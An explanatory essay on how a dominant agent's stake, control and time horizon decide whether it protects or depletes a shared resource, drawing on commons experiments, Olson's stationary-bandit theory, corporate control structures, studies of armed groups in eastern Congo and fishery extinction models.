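# When One Agent Controls Most Resources: How Concentrated Power Can Damage Shared Welfare

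## Agents, shared resources and unequal power

An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of goals, such as a person, firm, state or AI system. Agents often depend on resources that no single one of them produces or owns, such as a fishery, a river, a power grid or a stable climate. An agent that holds most of the resources in such a system, or has rights to act that the others lack, is the dominant agent, and the others are subordinate agents. A dominant agent may protect what everyone shares or deplete it, depending on its incentives. For example, a company that owns nearly every boat on a lake has good reason to leave fish for next year, but it may also empty the lake, sell the boats and invest the money elsewhere.

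### A commons with four agents

In *Bosses and Kings*, Cox, Ostrom and Walker (2011) built a laboratory game in which four agents share a pool of 40 tokens. Each token in the pool is worth $3, split equally among the agents, so an untouched pool is worth $120, or $30 each. Each agent may move up to ten tokens into a private account, where a token is worth only $1. All four choose once, simultaneously and anonymously.

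An agent that takes a token gains $1. The pool loses $3, and the agent's quarter of that loss is 75 cents, so its net gain is 25 cents. The other three lose 75 cents each, and the group as a whole is $2 poorer. These amounts don't depend on what the others do, so an agent that cares only about its own money takes all ten tokens.

| Agents taking ten tokens | Payoff to each taker | Payoff to each abstainer | Group total |
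| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | $30.00 | $120 |
| 1 | $32.50 | $22.50 | $100 |
| 2 | $25.00 | $15.00 | $80 |
| 3 | $17.50 | $7.50 | $60 |
| 4 | $10.00 | – | $40 |

An abstainer who starts taking always gains $2.50 (from $30 to $32.50 if nobody else takes, from $7.50 to $10 if everybody else does). But if all four take, each ends up with $10 instead of $30.

Dawes (1980), in *Social Dilemmas*, defined a social dilemma in general terms as a situation in which every individual does better by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the others do, but everyone does worse if all defect than if all cooperate. The last row of the table is also a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent gains by changing its own choice alone, so an outcome can be stable even when it is bad for everyone.

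The prediction for purely self-interested players is a benchmark for what money alone encourages, and people often do better. In Cox and colleagues' symmetric games, groups earned well over the predicted $40. Dawes explains this sort of result by noting that people also act on altruism, conscience and social norms, none of which appear in a table of payoffs.

The $2.25 that a taker imposes on the other three is an externality, a cost (or sometimes a benefit) that falls on people who did not agree to it. *The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968) made the idea famous with the example of a herdsman on an open pasture. He keeps all the proceeds from an extra animal but bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing, so he adds another, and so does every other herdsman. Hardin applied the same reasoning to pollution, which adds something harmful to the commons instead of taking something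 out. A factory releases its waste because its share of the damage costs less than cleaning up.

A pasture, like the token pool, is a common-pool resource: many can draw on it, and each unit one agent takes is gone for the rest. A public good, such as national defense, benefits everyone in the group whether or not they paid for it, and one person's benefit does not reduce another's. Using up a common pool and failing to fund a public good can carry the same incentives. Cox and colleagues ran a public-good version of their game in which each agent starts with $10 and may pay any part of it into a fund that triples the money and divides it equally among the four agents. Each dollar paid in returns 75 cents to the giver. If all four give everything, they get $30 each, and if nobody gives, they keep $10 each, as in the token pool game.

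An AI agent that served its owner perfectly would take all ten tokens, so this outcome requires neither malice nor a mistake. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that aligning each AI agent with the person or firm behind it does not prevent conflict if those people and firms want different things.

### Three meanings of concentration

There are at least three ways to make one of the four agents larger, and the everyday phrase "concentrated power" covers all of them.

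Making an agent rich does not by itself change its incentives. If it has an extra $1,000 in a bank account outside the game and the rules stay the same, a token still brings it 25 cents. Wealth affects the commons when it buys things like more boats or a say over the rules.

Another is to give the agent more control, so that its choices decide more of what happens to the resource. It could move last and have no ten-token limit. Cox and colleagues did this with a player they called a "king", and *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) repeated the design with AI agents. If the other three have left the pool alone, the dominant agent can now take all 40 tokens. Its payoff rises by $10, from $30 to $40, but the others' payoffs fall from $30 each to nothing, and the total drops by $80, from $120 to $40.

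The third is to change the dominant agent's stake, the fraction of any gain or loss in shared welfare that falls on it. Suppose it can still take as much as it likes, but is entitled to 40% of whatever stays in the pool instead of 25%. Each token it takes still brings in $1 but now costs it $1.20. It would earn $40 by emptying the pool and $48 by leaving the pool alone, so it takes nothing. The threshold is a stake of one third, at which the agent's share of the $3 that each token is worth in the pool equals the $1 it would get by taking the token. The economist Mancur Olson called a stake large enough to have this effect an encompassing interest.

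So in this simple game, an agent with complete control may ruin the commons or preserve it, depending only on its stake. That makes it important to know whether agents with more control usually have a larger stake too.

### How control and stake come apart

Control over a shared resource and a stake in it often don't go together. A minister can set the catch for an entire fishery while earning a salary that does not depend on how the fishery does. A village below a dam can bear most of the consequences of how the dam operates and have no say in it. The most exact evidence comes from companies, because corporate law defines control as votes and stake as a claim on profits, and lets founders separate the two.

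In *Stock Pyramids, Cross-Ownership, and Dual Class Equity*, Bebchuk, Kraakman and Triantis (2000) describe three ways to control a company while owning little of it. In a dual-class company, the controller's shares carry all or most of the votes, and the public buys shares with few or none. In a pyramid, a family owns half of company A, which owns half of company B, which owns half of company C. They assume that half the shares are enough for control at each level, so the family controls C. But of each dollar C earns, 50 cents reaches B, 25 cents reaches A and 12.5 cents reaches the family. With more levels, the family's stake shrinks toward zero with no loss of control. Cross-ownership, in which companies hold one another's shares and vote them as a block, has a similar effect.

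Large AI developers offer current examples. *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, a shareholder proposal on the website of the investor network PRI, reported that Mark Zuckerberg held 61% of the votes with roughly 13% of the shares. According to Hoffman (2026), in *Meta's new class of nonvoting stock lets Zuckerberg fund AI*, the new stock will let him pay for acquisitions and AI staff without diluting that control. Each issue would still reduce his fraction of the company. Anthropic has asked its shareholders to give its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and six co-founders collective voting control over most corporate matters, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic plans supervoting shares for its founders*, put Amodei's own holding at about 2%, though the seven together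 own more.

How much does the gap matter? Bebchuk and colleagues worked it out for a controller choosing between two projects. Project Y is worth more in total. Project X brings the controller an extra private benefit, say a contract for another business that the controller owns. The private benefit goes entirely to the controller, while the rest of the value goes to all shareholders in proportion to their holdings. If the controller's stake is α and the extra private benefit is ΔB, the controller picks the worse project whenever

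value of Y − value of X < ((1 − α) / α) × ΔB.

The fraction on the right is 1 when the stake is one half, 9 when it is one tenth and 99 when it is one hundredth. If the private benefit is a modest 3% of the value of X, a controller with a 50% stake rejects the better project when it is less than 3% better, while one with a 10% stake rejects it when it is less than 27% better. As the stake shrinks, the harm a controller will tolerate for a given private gain grows slowly at first, and then very fast.

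This calculation is about incentives, and Bebchuk and colleagues note that law and reputation may also restrain a controller. The data suggest that these restraints work only in part. Bennedsen and Nielsen (2004), in *Separating the Impact of Dual Class Shares, Pyramids and Cross-ownership*, studied more than 4,000 listed firms in 14 Western European countries and found lower firm values where control exceeded ownership. The effect was larger for dual-class shares than for pyramids and cross-holdings, and larger where the law protected investors less. In Raphael Amit's work on family firms, dual-class stock also went with lower value, but pyramids and voting agreements went with higher value. Firms that adopt these structures may also differ from other firms in ways that affect their value. It is safest to treat a gap between control and ownership as a warning sign, whose seriousness depends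 on how the controller got it and what else restrains them.

### Measuring concentration

The simplest measure is the largest agent's share: of wealth, of votes, of boats. The most common measure of inequality overall is the Gini coefficient. To compute it, take the difference between every pair of agents, add the differences up, and scale the result by the total and the number of agents. With n agents whose amounts are R₁ to Rₙ,

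G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2n Σᵢ Rᵢ).

It is 0 when everyone has the same amount. When one agent has everything, it equals 1 − 1/n, which is 0.75 for four agents and close to 1 for a large population.

The Gini coefficient and the largest share each leave out something that matters for a commons. The Gini coefficient is 0.25 if one agent holds 50% of the boats and three others hold a sixth each. It is also 0.25 if two agents hold 37.5% each and two others hold 12.5% each, though only in the first fishery does one agent have as many boats as all the others combined. The largest share distinguishes these cases, but it is 50% whether the leading agent faces three small competitors or one of its own size.

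Both also depend on what we choose to count. Zuckerberg holds about 13% of Meta's shares but 61% of its votes. A Gini coefficient for income or wealth does not directly show who makes the decisions or who is affected by them.

### Unequal shares and a smaller total

Neither measure reflects the total amount available to share. Four endings to the token game show this. In the last, which is hypothetical, someone gives the whole untouched pool to one agent.

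| Outcome | Payoffs | Total | Gini | Largest share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody takes | $30, $30, $30, $30 | $120 | 0 | 25% |
| All take ten tokens | $10, $10, $10, $10 | $40 | 0 | 25% |
| One agent takes all 40 tokens | $40, $0, $0, $0 | $40 | 0.75 | 100% |
| One agent receives the untouched pool | $120, $0, $0, $0 | $120 | 0.75 | 100% |

Shared welfare means the sum of all agents' payoffs. By that standard, the two $40 outcomes are equally bad, although one is perfectly equal, and giving the untouched pool to a single agent doesn't lower shared welfare at all. Most people would still object to that last outcome, and they may well be right, since hunger for three agents is serious even if a fourth is very comfortable. But their objection is about how the pool is divided rather than about waste. Anyone arguing that inequality lowers shared welfare has to show how it causes waste.

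Dawes pointed out that Hardin blurred this distinction. If the herdsman gains 1 and the pasture loses 1, value has only moved from many people to one. For a true dilemma, the loss must exceed the gain. In Dawes's example, ten herdsmen each own one bull, and their pasture can support ten bulls of 1,000 pounds each or eleven of 900 pounds each. A herdsman who adds the eleventh bull owns 1,800 pounds, a gain of 800. The other nine lose 900 pounds between them, so the total falls by 100 pounds.

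Dawes also raised a problem with adding up payoffs. It assumes that one agent's gain and another's loss can be measured in the same units, which is easy with dollars but hard with a driver's convenience and a cyclist's lung health. His definition of a dilemma avoids this problem because it depends only on whether each person would be better off, by their own measure, if everyone cooperated.

A dominant agent may not welcome a ban on taking from the pool. When all four agents take ten tokens, a ban would raise everyone from $10 to $30, so all four should welcome it. When one agent can take everything, the same ban would cost that agent $10. The waste is just as large, but the agent best placed to stop it now profits from it. The other three could each pay the dominant agent $5 to leave the pool alone, which would give it $45 and them $25 each. But somebody would have to enforce the deal, since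 the dominant agent could keep the payments and still empty the pool. Economists call this a commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit all sides fails because one side cannot be held to its promise.

### Five questions about a dominant agent

The token game leaves out many real-world factors that can lead a dominant agent to either preserve or empty the shared pool. The one factor already covered is the agent's stake. The agent preserves the pool if its stake is above one third and empties it if its stake is below that.

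The agent's *time horizon* matters when the resource renews itself. If an untouched pool pays the agent $30 every year, but emptying it earns $40 once and the pool never recovers, leaving it alone earns more in total by the second year. An agent that expects to be gone by then earns more by emptying it.

The tokens also exist without anyone's work, whereas real fisheries need crews and treasuries need taxpayers. In such settings, a dominant agent usually needs the others to some extent and loses by ruining them, at least until it can replace them.

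The game ends after one move, so nobody can use their $30 to challenge the dominant agent later. In games where they can, *fear of losing its place* may lead the dominant agent to empty the pool, even at its own expense, because having less money weakens its rivals.

The three subordinate agents can do nothing once the dominant agent has moved. In practice, a dominant agent's freedom to act depends on the others' *power to resist*, meaning their ability to leave, punish it, withhold their work or act together.

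## How a large stake can restrain a dominant agent

Suppose an act brings an agent a private gain of b and costs the group L in total, and the agent bears a fraction s of that cost. The fraction s is its stake. An agent that cares only about its own payoff goes ahead if

b > sL.

In the token game, b is $1 and L is $3, which gives the threshold of one third. The act wastes value whenever L is larger than b, so an agent with a stake of 1 never gains by wasting anything. An agent with a smaller stake gains from some wasteful acts, up to the point where the group loses 1/s dollars for each dollar the agent takes. That is $2 for a stake of one half and $100 for a stake of one hundredth. (The formula for the company controller is the same condition, except that it counts the loss net of the private gain.)

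*Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson, 1993) applies the rule to lobbies. A typical American lobby represents less than 1% of the country's earning capacity, so it has reason to keep pressing for favors until they cost society at least a hundred times what its members gain.

### One large member among small ones

A large stake can also lead an agent to pay for things that benefit everyone. In the public-good game from the last section, a fund triples whatever the four agents pay in. With equal shares, each dollar returns 75 cents to the giver, so a selfish agent gives nothing. If one agent instead receives 40% of the fund and the others 20% each, the large agent gets back $1.20 for each dollar, so it pays in its whole $10 even if nobody else contributes. The small agents get back only 60 cents per dollar and keep their money. The large agent ends up with $12 and each small one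 with $16.

Olson described this pattern in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A member with a large enough share of the benefit may supply a public good alone. The small members then free-ride, so the biggest member carries a disproportionate part of the cost. The group's total still rises from $40 with no provider to $60, but it would have been $120 if everyone had given.

Anthony Scott's *The Fishery: The Objectives of Sole Ownership* (1955) applied the idea to the extreme case, in which one owner holds the whole resource. When many boats compete, a fish that one captain leaves to grow and breed will probably end up in another captain's net. A sole owner gets the benefit of leaving it, and so has reason to limit the catch. A single AI agent acting for all the users of a resource would be in a similar position if it gave each user's losses equal weight. But Scott's argument covers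 only what the owner owns. A sole owner loses nothing when it underpays its crews or raises the price by catching less than buyers want.

### Roving and stationary bandits

Olson was interested in rulers who take their stake by force, rather than buying it as a fishery's owner might. He had read about Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s who used his army to suppress bandits. Warlords like him taxed their territories heavily and pocketed much of the money, yet most people in Feng's territory apparently preferred him to the bandits. This puzzled Olson, because Feng was robbing them too, and he stayed and kept doing it.

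Olson argued that staying in one place changes a thief's incentives. A roving bandit takes whatever it finds, since anything it leaves behind will go to the next bandit. People who expect such raids produce little, so there is soon little to steal. A stationary bandit, which keeps other thieves out and takes a regular share, earns more if its victims are alive and safe and have something to gain from working. So it limits its own theft and pays for order, and for other public goods if they raise taxable income enough. Olson compared such a ruler to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, rather than to a wolf.

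Olson thought that victims in a band of 50 or 100 people usually organize this protection themselves, without having to support a ruler. Each family gets a noticeable share of the benefit of peace and can see whether the others are doing their part. In a society of a million, each person bears the full burden of any contribution they make but gets only about a millionth of the benefit. Olson concluded that no large society had ever obtained order by agreement among its members, and that government had normally begun with whoever could organize the most violence.

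The comparison with a rancher also shows the limits of this restraint, because ranchers raise cattle for slaughter. A stationary bandit has an owner's reason to make its territory productive, but it also wants to take as much as it can. Olson thought the main harm from autocrats came from their appetite for military power, prestige and more territory, which, unlike an appetite for food, has no natural limit.

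### What a self-interested ruler chooses

McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, turned this argument into a model. Output Y depends on the tax rate T and on public spending G. Higher taxes discourage work and investment, so output falls as T rises. Public goods such as courts and roads make people more productive, so output rises with G. The ruler collects T·Y, spends G and keeps the difference:

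maximize T·Y(T, G) − G.

Write Y_T for the effect on output of a small rise in the tax rate (a negative number) and Y_G for the effect of one more small unit of public spending. At the ruler's best choice, neither a small change in T nor one in G can increase the surplus. Azfar and McGuire, in *The Natural Economic Advantage of Dictatorship over Democracy*, give the two conditions as

Y + T·Y_T = 0 and T·Y_G = 1.

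The first condition gives the tax rate that maximizes revenue. Raising the rate slightly collects more from existing output (the term Y), but it also shrinks output, and the ruler loses revenue equal to the fraction T of that reduction. The ruler raises taxes until these two effects cancel.

Dividing the second condition by T gives Y_G = 1/T. One more unit of public spending costs the ruler 1 and raises output by Y_G, but the ruler collects only a fraction T of that increase. With a tax rate of one half, a unit of spending that adds 3 to output brings the ruler 1.5, so the ruler funds it. A unit that adds 1.5 brings the ruler only 0.75, so the ruler doesn't fund it, even though society as a whole would gain. At this tax rate, the ruler stops spending when the last unit adds exactly 2 to output.

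The same condition, b > sL, applies here, with the tax rate as the stake. Unlike a shareholder, whose stake is given, the ruler chooses its own stake and can increase it only by taking more from everyone else.

Suppose, for example, that output is Y = 12(1 − T)√G, where T is the tax rate and G is spending on public goods. People then produce nothing if there are no public goods or if the tax rate is 100%. The ruler's surplus is 12T(1 − T)√G − G. Whatever G is, T(1 − T) is largest at T = 1/2, which makes the surplus 3√G − G. This is largest when √G = 1.5, so G = 2.25 and output is 12 × ½ × 1.5 = 9. The ruler collects 4.5, spends 2.25 and keeps 2.25, while the subjects keep the other 4.5.

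A government that serves the subjects spends all its revenue on public goods, so G = T·Y. Putting this into the output formula gives √G = 12T(1 − T), and the subjects keep (1 − T)Y = 144T(1 − T)³. The amount they keep is largest at T = 1/4, where public spending is 5.06, output is 20.25 and the subjects keep 15.19.

Without any government, output in this example would be zero. The selfish ruler's stake leads it to raise the total, including its own surplus, to 6.75. That is less than half of the 15.19 that a government acting for the subjects would achieve.

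Both governments in this example spend exactly a quarter of output on public goods. But the ruler takes another quarter for itself, and the extra tax makes the whole economy smaller. McGuire (2015), in *Investment in Public Capital, Distribution, and Governance*, notes that equal spending shares are a peculiarity of Cobb–Douglas production functions, from which the example takes its √G. He also qualifies the 1996 model's conclusion that more extractive governments ordinarily provide fewer public goods. When people can choose how much to work, heavy taxation may shrink the tax base so much that an autocrat spends more on public capital than a benign government would, to recover some of the loss. Impressive public works are therefore weak evidence that a ruler is limiting how much it takes.

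### Rulers who also earn a living

The ruler in the example has no income except taxes. Rulers who work or own businesses in the economy they tax lose earnings as well as tax revenue when output falls. Olson used this to explain why a selfish majority would tax less than a selfish autocrat. At the tax rate that maximizes revenue, a slight cut costs the treasury almost nothing, but it raises everyone's earnings, including the majority's.

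The table extends the example to a ruling group that earns some fraction of all private income and cares only about its own total.

| Ruling group's share of private income | Tax rate | Public spending | Output | Tax money the group keeps | All private income after tax |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50% | 2.25 | 9.00 | 2.25 | 4.50 |
| One fifth | 37.5% | 3.52 | 14.06 | 1.76 | 8.79 |
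| One third or more | 25% | 5.06 | 20.25 | 0 | 15.19 |

With a third of private income, the group stops taking anything for itself and taxes only to pay for public goods. Any further transfer would cost it at least as much in lost earnings as it brought in. McGuire and Olson proved a general version of this result. They called a group with a sufficient fraction of market income a "super-encompassing" interest, and showed that it redistributes nothing and provides an ideal level of public goods. (It is a coincidence that the threshold is one third both here and in the token game. A different output formula would give a different number.)

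The result depends on the group acting as one agent. Olson warned that many real democracies don't work like this, because small parties and interest groups each control some piece of policy but earn only a tiny fraction of national income.

### When the ruler's share is too small

The tax rate is also the ruler's stake in the economy, so anything that keeps taxes down weakens the ruler's interest in it. Suppose people in the example can hide their income, so that the ruler can collect at most 25% of it. The ruler then cuts public spending from 2.25 to 1.27, but lower taxes more than make up for this. Output rises to 10.13, and the subjects keep 7.59 instead of 4.5. But if the ruler can collect only 5%, it spends just 0.08 on public goods. Output falls to 3.25, and the subjects keep 3.09, less than they had when the ruler could tax freely.

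Acemoglu (2005) found a similar tradeoff in a model of a self-interested ruler who can also invest in public goods, presented in *Politics and Economics in Weak and Strong States*. A ruler who is too strong taxes so heavily that economic activity suffers, but one who is too weak also creates distortions. On this view, limiting what a dominant agent can take does the most good if the agent still receives enough to care whether the group as a whole prospers, or if someone else can provide the public goods.

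### Why a second, kinder government may not help

A benign local government may not fill the gap. Azfar and McGuire considered an extractive central ruler who lets a province tax itself and spend the money on its own public goods. They proved that, in their model, a provincial government that cares only about its citizens would neither tax nor spend.

In the example, the ruler has set the tax rate at 50% and public spending at 2.25. If the province adds one percentage point of tax, it raises about 0.09. The higher tax lowers output by roughly 0.18, and the extra public goods raise it by roughly 0.18, so output does not change and the citizens are poorer by the 0.09 they paid. The province would prefer lower taxes, even with fewer public goods, but it has no power over the ruler's share.

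Conversely, if a benign government is already in place and an autocrat starts taxing the same people, the benign government cuts its own taxes and spending until it shuts down. Azfar and McGuire concluded that in countries where an ethnic majority uses the state to extract money from minorities, giving a minority region its own elected government won't improve welfare there if the central government can still tax it as before.

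The proof treats local and central public goods as perfect substitutes, which is a strong assumption because a village school may do things that a national army doesn't. The model also leaves out a local government's ability to bargain with the ruler or help citizens resist, which in practice may be the most valuable thing a local government does.

### Armed groups in eastern Congo

Olson supported his theory with historical examples that he chose himself. Sánchez de la Sierra (2018), in *On the Origins of the State*, tested part of it with data from the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, where the government had lost control of large areas. Some of the armed groups there closely resembled small states. One, the NDC-R, controlled 108 villages, took a census to collect its monthly poll tax, and charged businesses a 10% tax, a rate it set to compete with the Congolese state's.

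Surveyors spent a week in each of 239 villages. With village elders and people from the mining trade, they reconstructed the yearly history since 1995 of each village and of the villages' 411 mining sites, which were on average ten hours' walk away. The study used two price shocks. In 2000, Sony's announcement of the PlayStation 2 set off a speculative rush for coltan, a mineral used in the console, and the price rose from $90 to $590 per kilogram before collapsing at the end of the year. The price of gold rose steeply after 2006. Armed groups in Congo caused neither price change, so Sánchez de la Sierra could compare places with and without each mineral as its price in the United States moved.

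Armed groups can take a share of coltan more easily than a share of gold. A coltan miner produces around 20 kilograms a day, which porters carry out in heavy bags along roads that an armed group can block. A gold miner produces a few grams a day and can hide them.

The coltan boom first brought fighting. The share of coltan municipalities that suffered an attack rose by 65 percentage points in 2000, compared with 25 points for gold municipalities. But armed groups also settled at the coltan mines, taxed the output and sold protection. Sánchez de la Sierra combined these activities into an index, and a doubling of the US coltan price raised it by 0.16 standard deviations. The effect came from mines near airstrips, where traders could fly the coltan out. A higher gold price had little such effect at the mines, but armed groups settled in the villages where miners' families lived and spent the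 money. A doubling of the gold price raised the corresponding village index by 0.33 standard deviations.

Groups set up administration where they collected revenue. When gold became more valuable, they introduced market taxes and opened tax offices in the villages. They dismantled village tax offices and courts when coltan became more valuable, apparently because taxing the mine was easier. This pattern fits Olson's theory well, but it also shows that a dominant agent has little reason to look after people whose output it doesn't tax.

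Whether villagers gained from having a stationary bandit depended on which one they had. Sánchez de la Sierra measured household welfare by cattle purchases, weddings (which are expensive) and migration into the village. Welfare was 0.24 standard deviations higher under a militia than with no stationary bandit, and 0.32 higher under Congolese army units, which also ran protection rackets. It was no higher under groups with foreign ties. Armed groups may have picked villages that were about to prosper anyway, so he also looked at villages that groups left under a 2003 peace agreement. By that method, a militia raised welfare by 0.71 standard deviations, and the main foreign-backed group had no clear effect.

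All of these groups taxed their villages, so an interest in future revenue can't explain the whole difference. Sánchez de la Sierra suggests that some groups also cared about the people they ruled, but the evidence is mixed. Village militias had by far the closest ties to the population, with 93% of their members sharing the village chief's ethnicity, compared with 29% in regional militias. Yet the welfare gain came from the regional militias. He suggests that village militias were too weak to protect anyone. Some protection may therefore require both a desire to help the population and enough force to keep other groups out.

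### What happened when the rebels lost their villages

A higher mineral price makes a place worth protecting, but it also attracts rivals who may drive out the current ruler, so the price shocks can't isolate the effect of having a claim on future output. *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence* (Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues, 2024), a later study of the same region, comes closer by examining a 2009 military operation that took that claim away from one armed group.

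The FDLR, a Rwandan rebel force, controlled most villages in the Basile chiefdom by 2009. It ran courts and collected about $65 a year from each household. Attacks by any armed group were half as common in its villages as elsewhere, but the FDLR still pillaged villages it did not control.

In March 2009 the Congolese army and the United Nations sent some 30,000 soldiers against at most 4,000 FDLR fighters. The rebels left their villages without a fight and moved into the forest nearby. The army took over much of the territory without guarding it well, so the rebels could still reach their former subjects but could no longer tax them.

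The FDLR rebels began to rob the villagers. Henn and colleagues compared villages that the FDLR had controlled in 2008 with other villages, before and after the operation. In their regression table, the yearly chance of an FDLR attack rose by 24 percentage points from a base of 7%, though their text describes a smaller rise, from 7% to 24%. Kidnappings and rapes also increased. The effect lasted four to five years, until the army had secured the area and the rebels moved away.

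The details don't fit revenge, an obvious alternative explanation. About 90% of the increase came from raids to steal, and attempts to retake territory didn't increase. The raiders mostly came when the army was absent, and chose richer households rather than those of officials or former fighters. Attacks by other armed groups on these villages didn't rise either, which makes a general breakdown of order unlikely. One villager told the researchers that armed groups without lasting control prefer to pillage because "there is nothing for them to save."

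The change was bad for the rebels too. An average raid took goods worth about $20 per household, less than a third of the yearly tax, and most villages did not suffer a raid every year. This fits Olson's theory, which implies that roving banditry leaves less for both sides. The villagers did pay less in regular taxes. The average village's yearly bill fell from $17,902 to $10,620, now paid informally to state officials. It is unclear whether this saving made up for any of the violence.

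Henn and colleagues interpret the result as evidence about time horizons, because the rebels no longer had a future in the villages. In terms of the condition b > sL, the rebels' stake in next year's output had fallen to zero, but they could still do harm. Weakening a dominant agent can therefore make it more dangerous if it loses its stake before its control. The Congolese government had earlier regained territory by bringing rebels into the army, and violence did not rise in those villages afterward. But this rewarded rebellion, and Henn and colleagues link it to later mutinies and new armed groups.

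An armed group may also keep order to protect income that doesn't come from taxing residents. Lessing, Blattman and colleagues studied gangs in Medellín, Colombia, where new internal borders drawn in 1987 left some blocks closer to state security forces than others. Gangs closer to those forces came to govern their neighborhoods more, mainly where drug profits were potentially largest. Gang leaders said that orderly, loyal neighborhoods kept the police away from the drug business.

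### Do autocrats raise growth?

The evidence from Congo concerns villages, where the worst alternative was close to Olson's world of roving bandits. People often extend the argument to whole countries, citing autocrats who presided over fast growth as proof that a ruler with a secure hold on an economy will develop it.

The economist William Easterly has objected to crediting autocrats with high growth, notably in *Benevolent Autocrats* (2011). Growth rates vary widely from one period to the next, especially in autocracies, for reasons that may have little to do with the ruler, such as commodity prices and recovery from wars. Some autocrats will therefore be in office during a boom by luck. Observers remember the booms and credit the ruler, while the many autocracies that stagnated get less attention. With such noisy data on so few rulers, it is hard to tell how much any autocrat contributed.

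A few successful dictatorships are therefore poor evidence for the size of the benefit. This doesn't refute Olson, who expected autocracies to perform badly over the long run and thought that fast growth under a capable dictator rarely outlasted one or two rulers. It also doesn't weaken the comparison of Congolese villages before and after 2009. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that an agent able to keep taxing people usually treats them better than it would if it could only rob them.

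## Short time horizons and gains made elsewhere

The sole owner of a fishery bears the whole cost of overfishing it, but most of that cost comes later, as smaller catches. The owner weighs future catches using its discount rate, the yearly return it demands for waiting. At a discount rate of 4%, the owner values $104 next year the same as $100 today.

In the early 1970s the mathematician Colin Clark showed that a private owner might push a fish stock below the level that gives the largest sustainable catch, and might even profit from wiping it out. Economists had thought that private ownership would protect a stock at any discount rate. *On the Contributions of Colin Clark to Fisheries Economics* (Munro and Sumaila, 2015) traces that view to a 1962 study of Pacific halibut by Crutchfield and Zellner, which concluded that a private owner would never push a stock below that level.

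### When selling every fish pays

Suppose a fish stock of x tonnes grows by rx(1 − x/K) tonnes a year, where K is the largest stock the water can support and r is the growth rate of a stock far smaller than K. Yearly growth in tonnes is low when there are few fish to breed or the water is crowded, and highest when the stock is half of K. Suppose also that the price of fish is constant and catching them costs nothing.

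The owner can leave one more tonne in the water, which changes yearly growth by r(1 − 2x/K), the derivative of the growth formula. Or it can sell the tonne and earn its discount rate, δ, on the money. It keeps selling as long as the money earns more, and stops when

r(1 − 2x/K) = δ, which gives x* = (K/2)(1 − δ/r).

Let K be 1,000 tonnes and r be 10%. An owner with a discount rate of zero keeps 500 tonnes and catches 25 tonnes a year forever. At 4%, the owner keeps only 300 tonnes and sells the other 200. The yearly catch falls from 25 tonnes to 21, but the money from the sale earns the equivalent of 8 tonnes a year. At 10% or above, the owner sells every fish, because this stock never grows by more than 10% a year.

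Because this owner has a stake of 1, selling off the stock isn't wasteful if everyone else discounts the future at the same rate and values the fish only as income. The group as a whole would then also prefer the money. The sell-off lowers shared welfare if the owner is less patient than the others, or if they lose something the owner can't charge them for. Munro and Sumaila expect both problems under private ownership, because they think private discount rates are probably higher than society's and that private owners give little weight to the value people place on a species simply existing.

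### Costs that protect a stock

Fishing usually becomes more expensive as fish become scarce, which gives the owner a second reason to leave some in the water: they make the rest cheaper to catch. The owner now stops selling when

r(1 − 2x/K) + (yearly saving in fishing costs ÷ profit per tonne) = δ,

where the saving is the one that comes from having one more tonne in the water. Suppose the cost of catching a tonne doubles whenever the stock halves, and equals the price when 200 tonnes remain. For the same fishery, the owner then keeps these amounts:

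| Owner's discount rate | Stock kept if fishing is free | Stock kept if costs rise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 500 tonnes | 600 tonnes |
| 4% | 300 tonnes | 483 tonnes |
| 12% | 0 | 346 tonnes |
| Only this season counts | 0 | 200 tonnes |

The last row matches a point in Scott's 1955 article on sole ownership. An owner that cares only about the current season fishes until the price just covers the cost, and competing boats would stop at the same point.

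Costs protect the stock completely only if they rise without limit as it shrinks. Sinn (1982), in *The Economic Theory of Species Extinction*, notes that this is plausible for fish scattered across an ocean but less so for herding species like the Peruvian anchovy, which may remain easy to catch down to the last one. If the last fish still sells at a profit, a high enough discount rate again leads to extinction. Clark's 1973 condition for extinction was a discount rate above 2r. The factor of 2 arises because leaving a fish in the water brings two returns, growth and lower fishing costs. Each is at most r if costs rise ever more steeply as the stock falls but stay below the price.

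Some species also can't recover once their numbers fall below a minimum. Sinn pointed out that rising costs won't save them if fishing is still profitable at that level. Cropper (1988), in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, proved that an owner may choose extinction even at a low discount rate if the stock is already close to the minimum, because rebuilding it would take too long. But a large stock may be safe even at a high discount rate if selling more fish at once brings in less for each one.

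Economists disagree about how often real owners would face these conditions. In 2007 Grafton and colleagues argued from data on actual fisheries that the most profitable stock is larger than the one giving the biggest sustainable catch, even at high discount rates. Clark, Munro and Sumaila (2010), in *Limits to the Privatization of Fishery Resources*, responded that the fear of extinction under private ownership is "not baseless". In a published comment on that paper, Grafton's side replied that nobody can presume extinction, even for a slow-growing species and a much higher discount rate. Kompas (2010) found that in Australia's Northern Prawn Fishery the price of prawns and the cost of fuel affected the most profitable stock size far more than the discount rate did.

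Much of this dispute is about harvesting costs. In the table, raising the discount rate from 4% to 12% removes the whole stock if fishing costs nothing, but less than a third of it if costs rise as fish become scarcer. Clark's result is therefore most worrying for resources that grow slowly and stay cheap to harvest, such as old forests, where the last trees are still easy to find.

### Rulers who expect a short reign

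The ruler in McGuire and Olson's model effectively reigns forever. Olson thought this made the model too optimistic, because many autocrats have good reason to expect a short reign. An autocrat gains by confiscating any asset that is worth more now than the taxes it would yield over the rest of the reign. Suppose a mill is worth 100 and yields 8 a year in tax. Ignoring interest, the mill is safe only if the ruler expects to stay for more than 12.5 years. At 4% interest, the ruler must expect to stay for almost 18 years, and above 8% no reign is long enough. This is Clark's result applied to tax revenue instead of fish.

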